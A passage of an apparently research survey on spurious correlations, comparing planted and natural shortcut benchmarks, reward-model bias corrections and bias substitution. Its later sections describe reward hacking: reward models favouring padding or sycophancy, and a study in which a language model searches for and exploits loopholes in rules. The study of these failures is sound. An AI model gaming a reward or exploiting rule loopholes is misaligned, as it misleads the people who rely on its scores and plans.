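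However, in Bell and colleagues' own runs, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, came first on Waterbirds with 86.98%, ahead of DFR. The earlier ranking used published scores, while in the new runs every method had access to the group labels. DFR needs group labels only for the small dataset used in its last step, so it probably loses some of its advantage when the other methods have them too.

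NICO++ also poses a different problem from Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues classify it as a test of unequal and missing groups, not of spurious correlation. They removed the rarest combinations of object and setting from the training data, so a network might have to recognise an object in a setting where it had never seen that object. *NICO++* (Zhang, 2023) compares the dataset with eight others and reports that it has the largest differences in the pictures and the smallest in how the pictures relate to the labels. A method that stops a network from relying on backgrounds may not help it with unfamiliar combinations.

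Scores on NICO++ are noisy as well. The test set has about 50 images for each of roughly 350 groups, and a method's score is its accuracy on the worst group. When that accuracy is near 38%, the sampling error with 50 images is about 7 points, which is larger than the 5.8-point standard deviation between methods. Some of the error cancels out because all methods are tested on the same images, but a method's exact rank still means little.

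### What a valid benchmark needs

Bell and colleagues therefore asked which benchmarks are worth comparing in the first place. They proposed three requirements:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measured this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies, which they also measured by a standard deviation.
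- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

ImageNetBG, which tests whether networks can recognise objects on swapped backgrounds, met none of the three criteria. Accuracy under ordinary training varied by only 0.65 points across its groups, and the methods' scores varied by 2.16 points, so a method's rank on such a benchmark is mostly due to chance.

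The amount of training data can affect how well a benchmark separates methods, even when the cue stays the same. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, ordinary training scored 69.0% on the changed test data and a network that saw only greyscale images scored 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%, which left much less room for any mitigation to improve on ordinary training.

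Convergent validity requires a definition of similarity. Bell and colleagues used the difficulty that the shortcut adds to the task, which they measured by training two models. One uses ordinary training. The other gives each training example a weight equal to the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so the second model gains much less from following the background. The statistic is

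K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ],

where X and Y are the test images and correct labels of the worst group, M_RW is the reweighted model and M_ERM is the ordinary one. For a single image, if the ordinary model gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted model gives it 0.75, K is ln(0.75 / 0.20) = 1.32. A K near zero means that discouraging the model from using the cue doesn't help it with the worst group.

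The researchers tested K on altered versions of Waterbirds. K rose when they made the background more predictive and when they added noise to the birds, which makes the intended task harder. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, which makes the cue less available. K thus responds to all three factors they think determine how a benchmark behaves. Replacing the reweighted model with one that minimises worst-group error gave nearly the same values, with a correlation of 0.97. But calculating K requires group labels, and K became less reliable when those labels contained errors.

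They also built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so the region predicts the label as strongly as the background does there. But a simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not tell the regions apart. K was 0.22, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds. The result fits the theory that a predictive cue does little harm if the model can't easily extract it, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

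To measure convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks and checked whether the correlation fell as the difference in K grew. It fell most steeply for Waterbirds and for Citybirds, a new benchmark that puts the same kind of bird cut-outs on city and country backgrounds. But Citybirds is a deliberate copy of Waterbirds with the same group sizes and the same K, so the two were almost certain to agree, and that agreement probably raised both validity scores.

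### Planted and natural benchmarks by K

The table below sorts seven image benchmarks by how artificial they are, based on how their makers built them. Some of the placements are debatable. The scores are from runs by Bell and colleagues, who don't sort the benchmarks this way.

| Benchmark | Origin of the cue | K | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Planted: coloured digits | 0.80 | LISA | 71.09% |
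| Waterbirds | Planted: pasted backgrounds | 1.32 | LISA | 86.98% |
| Citybirds | Planted: pasted backgrounds | 1.32 | ReWeight | 90.50% |
| MetaShift | Mostly natural: photographs of cats and dogs, grouped by scene | 0.18 | ReSample | 80.00% |
| NICO++ | Mostly natural: photographs, with rare combinations removed from training | −0.47 | Focal | 37.78% |
| CheXpert | Natural: chest X-rays from one hospital | 1.35 | CBLoss | 75.08% |
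| CelebA | Natural: celebrity portraits | 2.39 | DFR | 87.78% |

K doesn't separate the planted benchmarks from the natural ones. The three planted benchmarks have values between 0.80 and 1.32, while the others range from −0.47 to 2.39. Waterbirds has a value much closer to that of CheXpert, which contains real X-rays, than to that of Colored MNIST. The cue can therefore add a similar amount of difficulty in a planted benchmark and a natural one, and that amount can differ greatly between two natural benchmarks.

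*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* groups datasets in a similar way. It puts CelebA with Colored MNIST and Waterbirds because all three have simple cues whose link to the label changes sharply. It predicts that methods that use group labels will do well on these datasets. It contrasts them with collections such as DomainBed, where the differences between training and test data are subtler and involve many features.

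Similar values of K can have different causes. In CheXpert, the task is to decide whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the groups combine the answer with the patient's race and gender. Yang and colleagues classify this dataset as having unequal groups and unequal classes but no spurious correlation. Weighting examples by group size also corrects for unequal classes, so a high K may partly reflect unequal classes. Two other results support this explanation. Under ordinary training, accuracy varied more across groups on CheXpert (a standard deviation of 31.5 points) than on Waterbirds (12.7 points). The best method on CheXpert, CBLoss, was also designed for unequal classes and not for shortcuts.

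### Choosing a method for a natural dataset

Bell and colleagues then tested a way to choose a method for a new dataset. They treated each dataset in turn as new, found the valid benchmark with the closest K, and used the method that had done best there. They compared this method with the one with the best average over all benchmarks and the one with the best average over only the valid benchmarks.

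The recipe beat the choice based on all benchmarks on six of the eight datasets tested. If the two were equally likely to win on each dataset, the recipe would do at least that well about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence in its favour. In two of the eight cases, the closest benchmark was planted and the dataset was natural or mostly natural. These two cases are the most relevant to whether planted tests can guide the choice of a mitigation.

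| | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Closest benchmark | Citybirds | Colored MNIST |
| Difference in K | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Method chosen from the closest benchmark | ReWeight, 73.95% | LISA, 72.31% |
| Method chosen from all benchmarks | GroupDRO, 71.82% | GroupDRO, 75.90% |
| Method chosen from valid benchmarks | ReSample, 74.21% | ReSample, 80.00% |
| Best method on the dataset itself | CBLoss, 75.08% | ReSample, 80.00% |

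On CheXpert, the method chosen using Citybirds, a planted benchmark, did about 2 points better than the choice based on all benchmarks and about 1 point worse than the best possible choice. On MetaShift, the method chosen using Colored MNIST, also planted, did 3.6 points worse than the choice based on all benchmarks and 7.7 points worse than the best. This difference fits the idea that a benchmark's similarity to the target dataset matters more than whether its shortcut is planted. Citybirds matched CheXpert almost exactly in K, while Colored MNIST was far from MetaShift and was chosen only because every other valid benchmark was further away.

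For two natural datasets, the closest benchmark was planted, and the average over valid benchmarks gave a better choice of method than that benchmark did. For the other six datasets, the closest benchmark and the dataset were either both planted or both natural, and the benchmark's winner always did at least as well as the choice based on valid benchmarks. If the two failures had fallen on datasets at random, they would have fallen on these two about one time in 28.

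This pattern weakly suggests that artificiality matters even when K is similar. But Bell and colleagues didn't set out to test this, and the margin on CheXpert was only 0.26 points. The poor match is a clear alternative explanation for the MetaShift result. The MetaShift scores are also imprecise because the test set has only 874 images in four groups, so a score near 75% has a sampling error of about 3 points for a group of average size.

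Rankings can also change between two planted benchmarks. LISA was the best method on Waterbirds, but on Citybirds, a near copy, it scored 88.52%, 2 points below ReWeight and about 1 point below the method chosen based on all benchmarks. Since the winner can change even between such similar benchmarks, a different winner on a natural dataset doesn't prove that planted cues are unrepresentative. When the best methods have nearly equal scores, how far a chosen method falls below the best one is more informative than whether it ranks first.

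By that measure, a few methods are reasonably safe choices. Bell and colleagues found that ReWeight, ReSample, GroupDRO and CRT combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. All four make rare or poorly predicted examples count for more during at least part of training. Planted tests may therefore be more useful for identifying a family of methods that works than for ranking the methods within it.

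### When the natural test is at fault

A method can do well on a planted test and badly on a natural one because the natural test is flawed. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Stanford HAI account described earlier, makes this argument. It points out that ordinary training often has the highest accuracy on popular tests with new kinds of data. On these tests, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on the new data too, a pattern that *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) named.

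Some researchers have taken this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen and colleagues argue instead that the tests don't contain the kind of change that would make a shortcut fail. They derived the conditions under which a test reveals reliance on a shortcut and showed that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had the pattern.

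The earlier example with a camera tint shows how such a test can reverse a ranking. Shape points to the correct class in 80% of images, and colour does so in 90% of the training images. Suppose ordinary training produces a network that follows colour, while a mitigation produces one that follows shape. The two networks would score as follows on three tests:

| Test | Colour agrees with the correct class | Ordinary training | Mitigation |
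|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, with colour reversed | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Natural, with slightly different cameras | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| Natural, with very different cameras | 60% | 60% | 80% |

The mitigation removes the same cue in all three cases, but it looks harmful in the second test because colour is still more reliable than shape there. Relying on colour lowers accuracy only when colour agrees with the class in fewer than 80% of images. Comparing the first two tests would suggest that success on planted cues doesn't carry over, even though the mitigation worked as intended.

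*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar condition, that a useful test either reverses the unwanted correlation or makes the cue a much weaker signal. Colored MNIST clearly meets this condition because its test set reverses the correlation. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a training set with colour reversed, the methods' worst results came much closer to their typical ones. The benchmark is hard mainly because the usual training sets don't prepare a model for the reversal.

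Averaging over a natural test set can also hide harmful changes. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models on each of several datasets. They then searched the test data for a subset on which models that were more accurate on familiar data did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86 over the whole test set, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total).

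A search for a negative correlation might find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one set of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The negative correlation persisted, even when the two sets contained different types of network. Image difficulty didn't explain it, because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The share of images affected varied widely between test sets. For PACS, which tests object recognition across artistic styles, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the images.

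The researchers attribute these subsets to shortcuts, which is plausible but hard to confirm, because models that had learned the old labels best would also do worst at the new hospital if doctors there had labelled some conditions differently. The warning sign also has exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can break the usual pattern in both synthetic and real data.

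Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, checked whether common out-of-distribution tests of question answering reveal shortcuts that researchers had already documented. The tests varied greatly in how well they did this, and some did much worse than a simple evaluation on data similar to the training data. One reason was that the same shortcuts worked in both the training data and the test data.

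This objection is weaker against the comparison by Bell and colleagues than against comparisons of average accuracy, because worst-group accuracy doesn't average such failures away. But worst-group accuracy only detects failures caused by the cue that defines the groups. If a network trained on CheXpert relied on a scanner's markings, groups based on race and gender might not reveal it. Judging by K, the cue also seems to add little difficulty on MetaShift and NICO++, so poor results there are weak evidence of how well a mitigation handles a harmful natural shortcut.

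### How much 22 methods can show

Small numbers limit what these comparisons can establish. With n methods, a correlation r between their scores on two benchmarks differs from zero at the 5% level only if

|r| > t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t is the critical value for n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 22 methods, t is 2.086 and the threshold is about 0.42. If scores on a planted and a natural benchmark had a correlation of 0.3, the data could not rule out that they were unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would pass the threshold, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.10 to 0.76, which covers both a nearly useless planted test and a good one. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 four times out of five would take about 85 methods.

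The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation assumes that the methods are independent. Several of the 22 methods give more weight to rare examples in only slightly different ways, and they tend to succeed or fail together. Comparing every pair of benchmarks can also produce false positives. Eight benchmarks form 28 pairs, and on average one or two of these would pass the threshold by chance even if no scores were related.

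Salaudeen and colleagues avoided this limit by varying the design, size and settings of ordinary networks. They trained enough models that adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%, which took 1,010 models for one dataset and 610 for another. Nobody has a thousand different mitigations to compare, and even that many would not make up for the shortage of benchmarks. Only three benchmarks in the table have planted cues, and two of those are nearly the same.

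The comparison also gave every method the group labels for training and for choosing the best settings. Earlier work cited by Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead. Yang and colleagues recovered much of this loss by choosing settings based on worst-class accuracy, which doesn't require knowing the cue. The rankings by Bell and colleagues depend on group labels, so they apply only to natural cues that someone has already found and labelled.

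## Experiments that remove one cue and test for others

A more direct test than comparing rankings is to correct a model's reliance on one cue and then measure its reliance on cues the correction did not target. If robustness to the chosen cue extended to unknown ones, the model would rely less on the untargeted cues too.

### Two planted cues at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds and adding an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of images, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25%.

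The researchers measured reliance on a cue by how far accuracy fell when only that cue was misleading. Some mitigations used labels for one cue, and others used labels for both. One mitigation, subsampling, discards training images until all groups are the same size.

| Training method | Cue labels provided | Drop with misleading background | Drop with misleading object | Drop with both misleading |
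|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Subsampling | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Subsampling | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

All four methods that used labels for only one cue made the network rely more on the other, a pattern Li and colleagues compare to the game Whac-A-Mole. However, accuracy on images where both cues were misleading improved every time. A benchmark that reported only worst-group accuracy would therefore have recorded an improvement without showing the greater reliance on the second cue.

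Methods that infer the cue from a network's mistakes had the same problem. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary network briefly, then trains a second one that gives more weight to the examples the first got wrong. The final drops were 8.1 points for the background and 13.3 for the object when the first network made one pass over the data, and 23.3 and 5.3 when it made two. An ordinary network mostly follows the background after one pass but follows both cues about equally after two, so the cue inferred from its mistakes depends on when training stops.

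### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, often with the name of a carton factory. To test whether networks used it, they added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image to make the test set ImageNet-W. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 points. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, because none of the original validation pictures of cartons had the watermark.

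Versions of CLIP that were never trained on ImageNet also recognised cartons better when the watermark was added. The researchers found similar watermarks in LAION, a web collection used to train some of these versions. ImageNet-W uses a planted watermark to measure reliance on a natural cue.

They then tried to correct three natural cues in a ResNet-50, one at a time, by retraining its last layer on altered images:

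- Adding watermarks to training images cut the accuracy lost to watermarks from 25.4 to 5.8 points. The losses from changed textures and backgrounds hardly moved.
- Changing textures cut the loss on one texture test from 69.4 to 64.0 points. The watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points.
- Changing backgrounds reduced the background loss from 5.2 to 4.7 points. The carton boost again rose from 30 to 36 points.

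The researchers interpret these results as another case of Whac-A-Mole, but the evidence is much weaker than on UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a six-point rise in the carton boost amounts to three images. The results show fairly clearly that correcting one natural cue did little to reduce reliance on the others, but not that it increased that reliance much.

Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image and learns how much weight to give each. It reduced the three drops on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But users have to know the types of shortcut in advance to produce the altered images.

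### How correcting one cue exposes another

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a linear model in which every feature has a fixed strength. The margin of an image is

margin = intended feature + cues that agree with the label − cues that contradict it,

counting only the cues that nobody has corrected. The model is right if the margin is positive. Suppose the intended feature has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2. If only the background is misleading, the margin is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the answer is right. After a correction removes the object's influence, the margin is 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The object had been compensating for the background.

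If both cues are misleading, the same correction raises the margin from −3 to −1. The paper proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as researchers correct more cues, although accuracy on other groups can fall. It also proves that researchers don't have to correct every cue, because the model is right on every group once the intended feature outweighs all the remaining cues together.

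Experiments with deep networks mostly gave the same result. On the Waterbirds version with an added watermark, training on swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. A harsher test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, four of which the researchers corrected. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on groups where only the other four cues could mislead. It fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and improved in none.

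That is strong evidence that robustness to one planted cue does not spread to others, but the size of the loss depends on the design. In the four-cue task, every cue was stronger than the animal, and a network could reach only about 73% accuracy from the animal alone. A pretrained network that recognises the animals well would lose less.

*MiMu* (2025), a method for mitigating several shortcuts at once, leaves unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts to further research. Standard tests wouldn't reveal either because, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, they mainly confirm that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know about.

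### From planted cues to HANS

A similar problem came up earlier in research on language inference. Models trained on MultiNLI often predict entailment when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. The HANS challenge set, published in 2019, contains sentence pairs for which this rule fails. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains the words "the actor danced" but doesn't imply them.

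He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first trained a deliberately limited classifier on features they suspected of carrying a bias, such as the hypothesis alone or the words the two sentences share. They then trained the main model so that the two models' combined prediction was correct:

p_combined(y) ∝ p_limited(y) · p_main(y).

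Suppose the limited classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90, while the untrained main model gives each of the three labels 1/3. The combined probability is 0.90, so the push towards the correct label is proportional to 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. If the limited classifier gives the correct label only 0.05, the push is 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the suspected features can't explain. After training, only the main model is used.

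He and colleagues first tested this with a planted cue that revealed the label in the SNLI training data but not in the test data. When most training examples had the cue, ordinary models became much less accurate, while the corrected ones stayed about equally accurate. The method also helped on two challenge sets with natural biases, most of all when the limited classifier's features matched the bias being tested. The planted-cue result thus showed that the method could remove a cue the researchers had specified, but its success on a natural cue depended on how well they had specified it.

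Other work from the same year also relied on researchers knowing the natural cues in advance. With a similar combination of models, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) reached 67.9% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) gained 4.4 and 7.4 points with two methods, but built its limited classifier partly from the word-overlap rules that HANS tests.

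Researchers then tried to debias models without knowing the biases in advance. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) used a planted cue in MultiNLI to study how the amount of bias affects a model. Accuracy on test examples that contradicted the cue was 61.7% when 90% of the training examples were biased and 78.5% when 60% were. Accuracy on the original test set stayed near 84%.

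*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced the hand-made limited classifier with a small language model that saw the full input, on the assumption that a weak model would pick up the biases by itself. This comes closer to testing on unknown cues. On HANS pairs like the one about the dancing doctor, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 35.7%. But on pairs where the shared words do indicate entailment, it fell from more than 99% to between 72% and 86%, depending on the type of sentence.

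The same paper tested the model on the hard MultiNLI questions, which a classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets wrong. The corrected model's accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 76.7% after ordinary training. The correction reduced reliance on word overlap but did not improve accuracy on questions where the hypothesis-only bias, a second natural bias in the dataset, fails. The method was not set up to target either bias.

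HANS remains difficult for small models. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, ordinary training on MultiNLI gave a score of 59.0% on HANS. Training on 12 kinds of automatic rewrites raised the score to 64.7%. Selecting rewrites based on the model's mistakes, in an attempt to identify the cue, gave 62.8%, so broad variation worked at least as well.

### Bias substitution in reward models

Correcting a reward model can have similar side effects. Lamparth and colleagues define reward bias substitution as a correction that reduces one bias but leads the policy to change another irrelevant feature, without improving the true quality of its answers. They classify corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original.

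| True quality of the answers | Other irrelevant features stay the same | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed collection of answers, called an audit set. In the simplest case, they estimate how much the reward r depends on length there and subtract that part:

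r_corrected = r − g · length,

where g is the estimated dependence. On the audit set, the corrected reward then no longer depends on length, and its dependence on other features is unchanged. But the policy writes its own answers, in which the features may be related differently.

Suppose, for example, that the reward is length plus confidence, and that in the starting policy's answers both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If β, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, is 1, training raises average confidence by 1 + ρ. After the correction removes length from the reward, training raises it by 1.

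If ρ is zero, the correction doesn't affect confidence. If the policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, so that ρ is −0.5, average confidence rises by 0.5 without the correction and by 1 with it. The audit set is the same in both cases, so no score computed on it can reveal the difference.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting policies for which the same reward, correction and audit set lead to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. An audit can't distinguish these outcomes even when the true quality of every answer in the set is available. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Measuring true quality and every irrelevant feature in the trained policies' own answers is enough to distinguish the outcomes, which follows almost directly from the definitions.

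To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a leading reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and did four training runs for each value of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
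| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of confidence as a sign of a correct answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and the multiple-choice score showed no problem. But the policy became much worse at open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty did not have these effects, so the penalty caused them. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user objected, did not change significantly.

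It is less certain that this is substitution. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, and the penalty may have harmed accuracy directly, for example by teaching the policy to answer with too little reasoning. At λ = 8, the answers were shorter than before training, so the penalty may have been too strong. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at that setting is also wide, from 29% to 52%. The experiment shows that correcting one known bias can cause harm elsewhere, but not that the reward for confidence caused it.

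Length and sycophancy are also linked in existing chatbots. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the question. A penalty on length could therefore favour sycophantic answers, although the training experiment found no clear sign of this.

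Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published length correction on five reward models, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. On general questions, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled together. But best-of-N compares answers to the same question, and among those, the four newer reward models preferred shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length bias. On maths questions, all five preferred longer answers after the correction. The correction therefore failed to remove even the cue it targeted, although the pooled correlation was close to zero.

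The researchers found that none of 30 published works on mitigating such biases had enough evidence to rule out substitution. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one reported or repeated test. Another 12 reported better answers from the resulting policy but did not track the other features needed to rule out substitution.

The proposed remedy is for developers to use the corrected reward for best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, then report answer quality along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This would reveal many side effects that an audit set misses, but only in the features measured. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer could claim at most that no substitution occurred among those features.

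### Biases that a linear correction can remove

Some natural biases are much easier to correct than others. Fein and colleagues compared several in five reward models. For each bias, they collected pairs of answers that differed in one property, such as length, and averaged the model's internal activations for each side. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation h:

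h_corrected = h − (p · h)p.

The correction worked reasonably well for length, expressions of uncertainty and, in three of the five models, the position of an answer among several options. Before the correction, starting a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Several newer reward models penalised length, unlike the older one that favoured padded solutions. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage long answers, and the models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their attempt to remove a natural bias seems to have produced the opposite one. Removing the length direction reduced both kinds of error.

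The correction for length also worked on new kinds of text. Fein and colleagues had found the direction using school maths problems, but on a broad set of chatbot answers the correction cut the older model's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across all five models on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. This tested the same cue in a different setting, so it doesn't show whether the correction would protect against a different cue.

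The same method did not work for sycophancy. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this preference without also making the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or causing other problems.

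The reward models also favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues class this bias as resistant too, because style is mixed up with content. The correlation averaged only about 0.1, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model.

A linear correction worked best on biases that an experimenter could plant with a single edit, by padding an answer, adding a phrase or moving an option. No single edit can reproduce sycophancy, because whether agreement is a flaw depends on whether the user is right. A correction's success on planted phrases is therefore weak evidence that it would work on sycophancy.

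### Methods that search for the cues

Methods that don't need a named cue provide the strongest evidence that robustness can extend further. In tests reported in *Peel, Don't Whack*, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5% without cue labels, ahead of GroupDRO and DFR. It also raised accuracy on CelebA, which has a natural shortcut, from 44.8% to 82.4%. But it brought no improvement on two hard versions of Spawrious, so a method that doesn't need a named cue won't necessarily work on every cue.

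The paper's own method compares images that a network finds difficult with ones it classifies confidently. Language models suggest what differs between them, and an image editor changes those features to test the suggestions. The method improved worst-group accuracy on all five benchmarks with planted cues but failed on CelebA, the only benchmark with a natural cue, where accuracy was 42.8%. The search correctly identified gender as the cue, but the method couldn't produce enough acceptable edits to correct for it. Planted backgrounds are easier to replace than a person's apparent gender, so in this case the planted benchmarks made the method look more effective than it was on a natural cue.

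A similar approach to reward models is the subject of He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*. They trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another, and checked the explanations by adding or removing the proposed feature. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six suspicious preferences:

- padding
- polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details
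- adding loosely related material
- very firm advice
- precise statements of uncertainty

They then added these features to the worse answer in existing preference pairs and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better answer. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of ordinary preference data. They tested the models on RewardHackBench, a separate benchmark with five categories of flawed answers.

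| Reward model | All categories: before | All categories: ordinary data | All categories: targeted data | Broken reasoning: ordinary data | Broken reasoning: targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

Ordinary data alone accounted for 60% to 71% of the overall improvement. Most of the benchmark's categories overlap with the six preferences. Its style and surface categories resemble polished wording and padding, and its off-topic category resembles adding loosely related material. Improvement in these categories mostly means the reward models handled new examples of familiar cues.

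Broken reasoning is the best test of whether the benefit extends to flaws the data did not target, because none of the six preferences concerns faulty logic. In this category, targeted data improved two of the three models by 4 to 5 points more than ordinary data did. Judging by the scores, the category seems to have 140 questions, so the difference is only six or seven answers. This is some evidence that the benefit can extend to other flaws, perhaps because a model relies more on substance once it relies less on polish.

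The search was also not fully blind, because He, Wu and colleagues trained their explainer on data that included two collections of known reward-model biases. One came from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose five suspected biases included length and jargon. The explainer could therefore have learned from these examples what kind of bias to look for.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model's own scores to find its failures. The scores guide a language model to write good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad ones that it scores too high. Training the reward model on a small number of these failures improved its robustness by an average of 35% to 45% on two collections of preference data, without lowering its accuracy on familiar data. Policies trained with the corrected reward model also kept the quality of their answers.

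Because the search doesn't start from a list of suspected features, it could find biases that no researcher would think to plant, but it could still miss a preference for something as rare as triple spaces. An average improvement in robustness also doesn't show whether the model improved only on new examples of the failures found or also on new kinds of failure. To find out, researchers could leave one type of cue out of both the search and the training, then test the corrected model on that type alone.

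## Experiments that put planted and natural flaws side by side

Studies that run planted and natural flaws through the same pipeline avoid many of the differences between separate benchmarks. Only a few such studies exist, and in each one the two kinds of flaw differ in more than their origin.

### Real and invented loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated environments, each governed by a set of rules. A language model writes plans that earn points under the rules, for example by reaching a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's ticket conditions. The 32 historical environments use real regulations without the later amendments that closed their loopholes. For the 20 synthetic environments, GPT-5.1 wrote regulations around a type of loophole that the researchers specified,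 such as a threshold that people can stay just below. The 20 fictional environments keep the rules and loopholes of the synthetic ones but move them to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

The prompt for the model, Qwen3-30B, contains the rules and the scoring criteria but no request to find a loophole. A second model determines which actions a plan involves, what they lead to and how many points they earn. When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a rule that closes it, and the search continues.

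Liu and colleagues compared four search methods, allowing each 60 plans per environment. Best-of-N writes all the plans at once. IterPrompt prompts the same model repeatedly and includes the growing list of closed loopholes. EvoPrompt combines and varies high-scoring plans. Reinforcement learning also gives the model the list, but updates the model's weights after each round. The table gives recall, the share of the known loopholes that at least one plan exploited, with each method's rank in brackets.

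| Method | Historical | Synthetic (planted) | Fictional (planted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% (2) | 44.15% (4) | 60.60% (1) |
| IterPrompt | 42.81% (4) | 46.46% (3) | 50.92% (4) |
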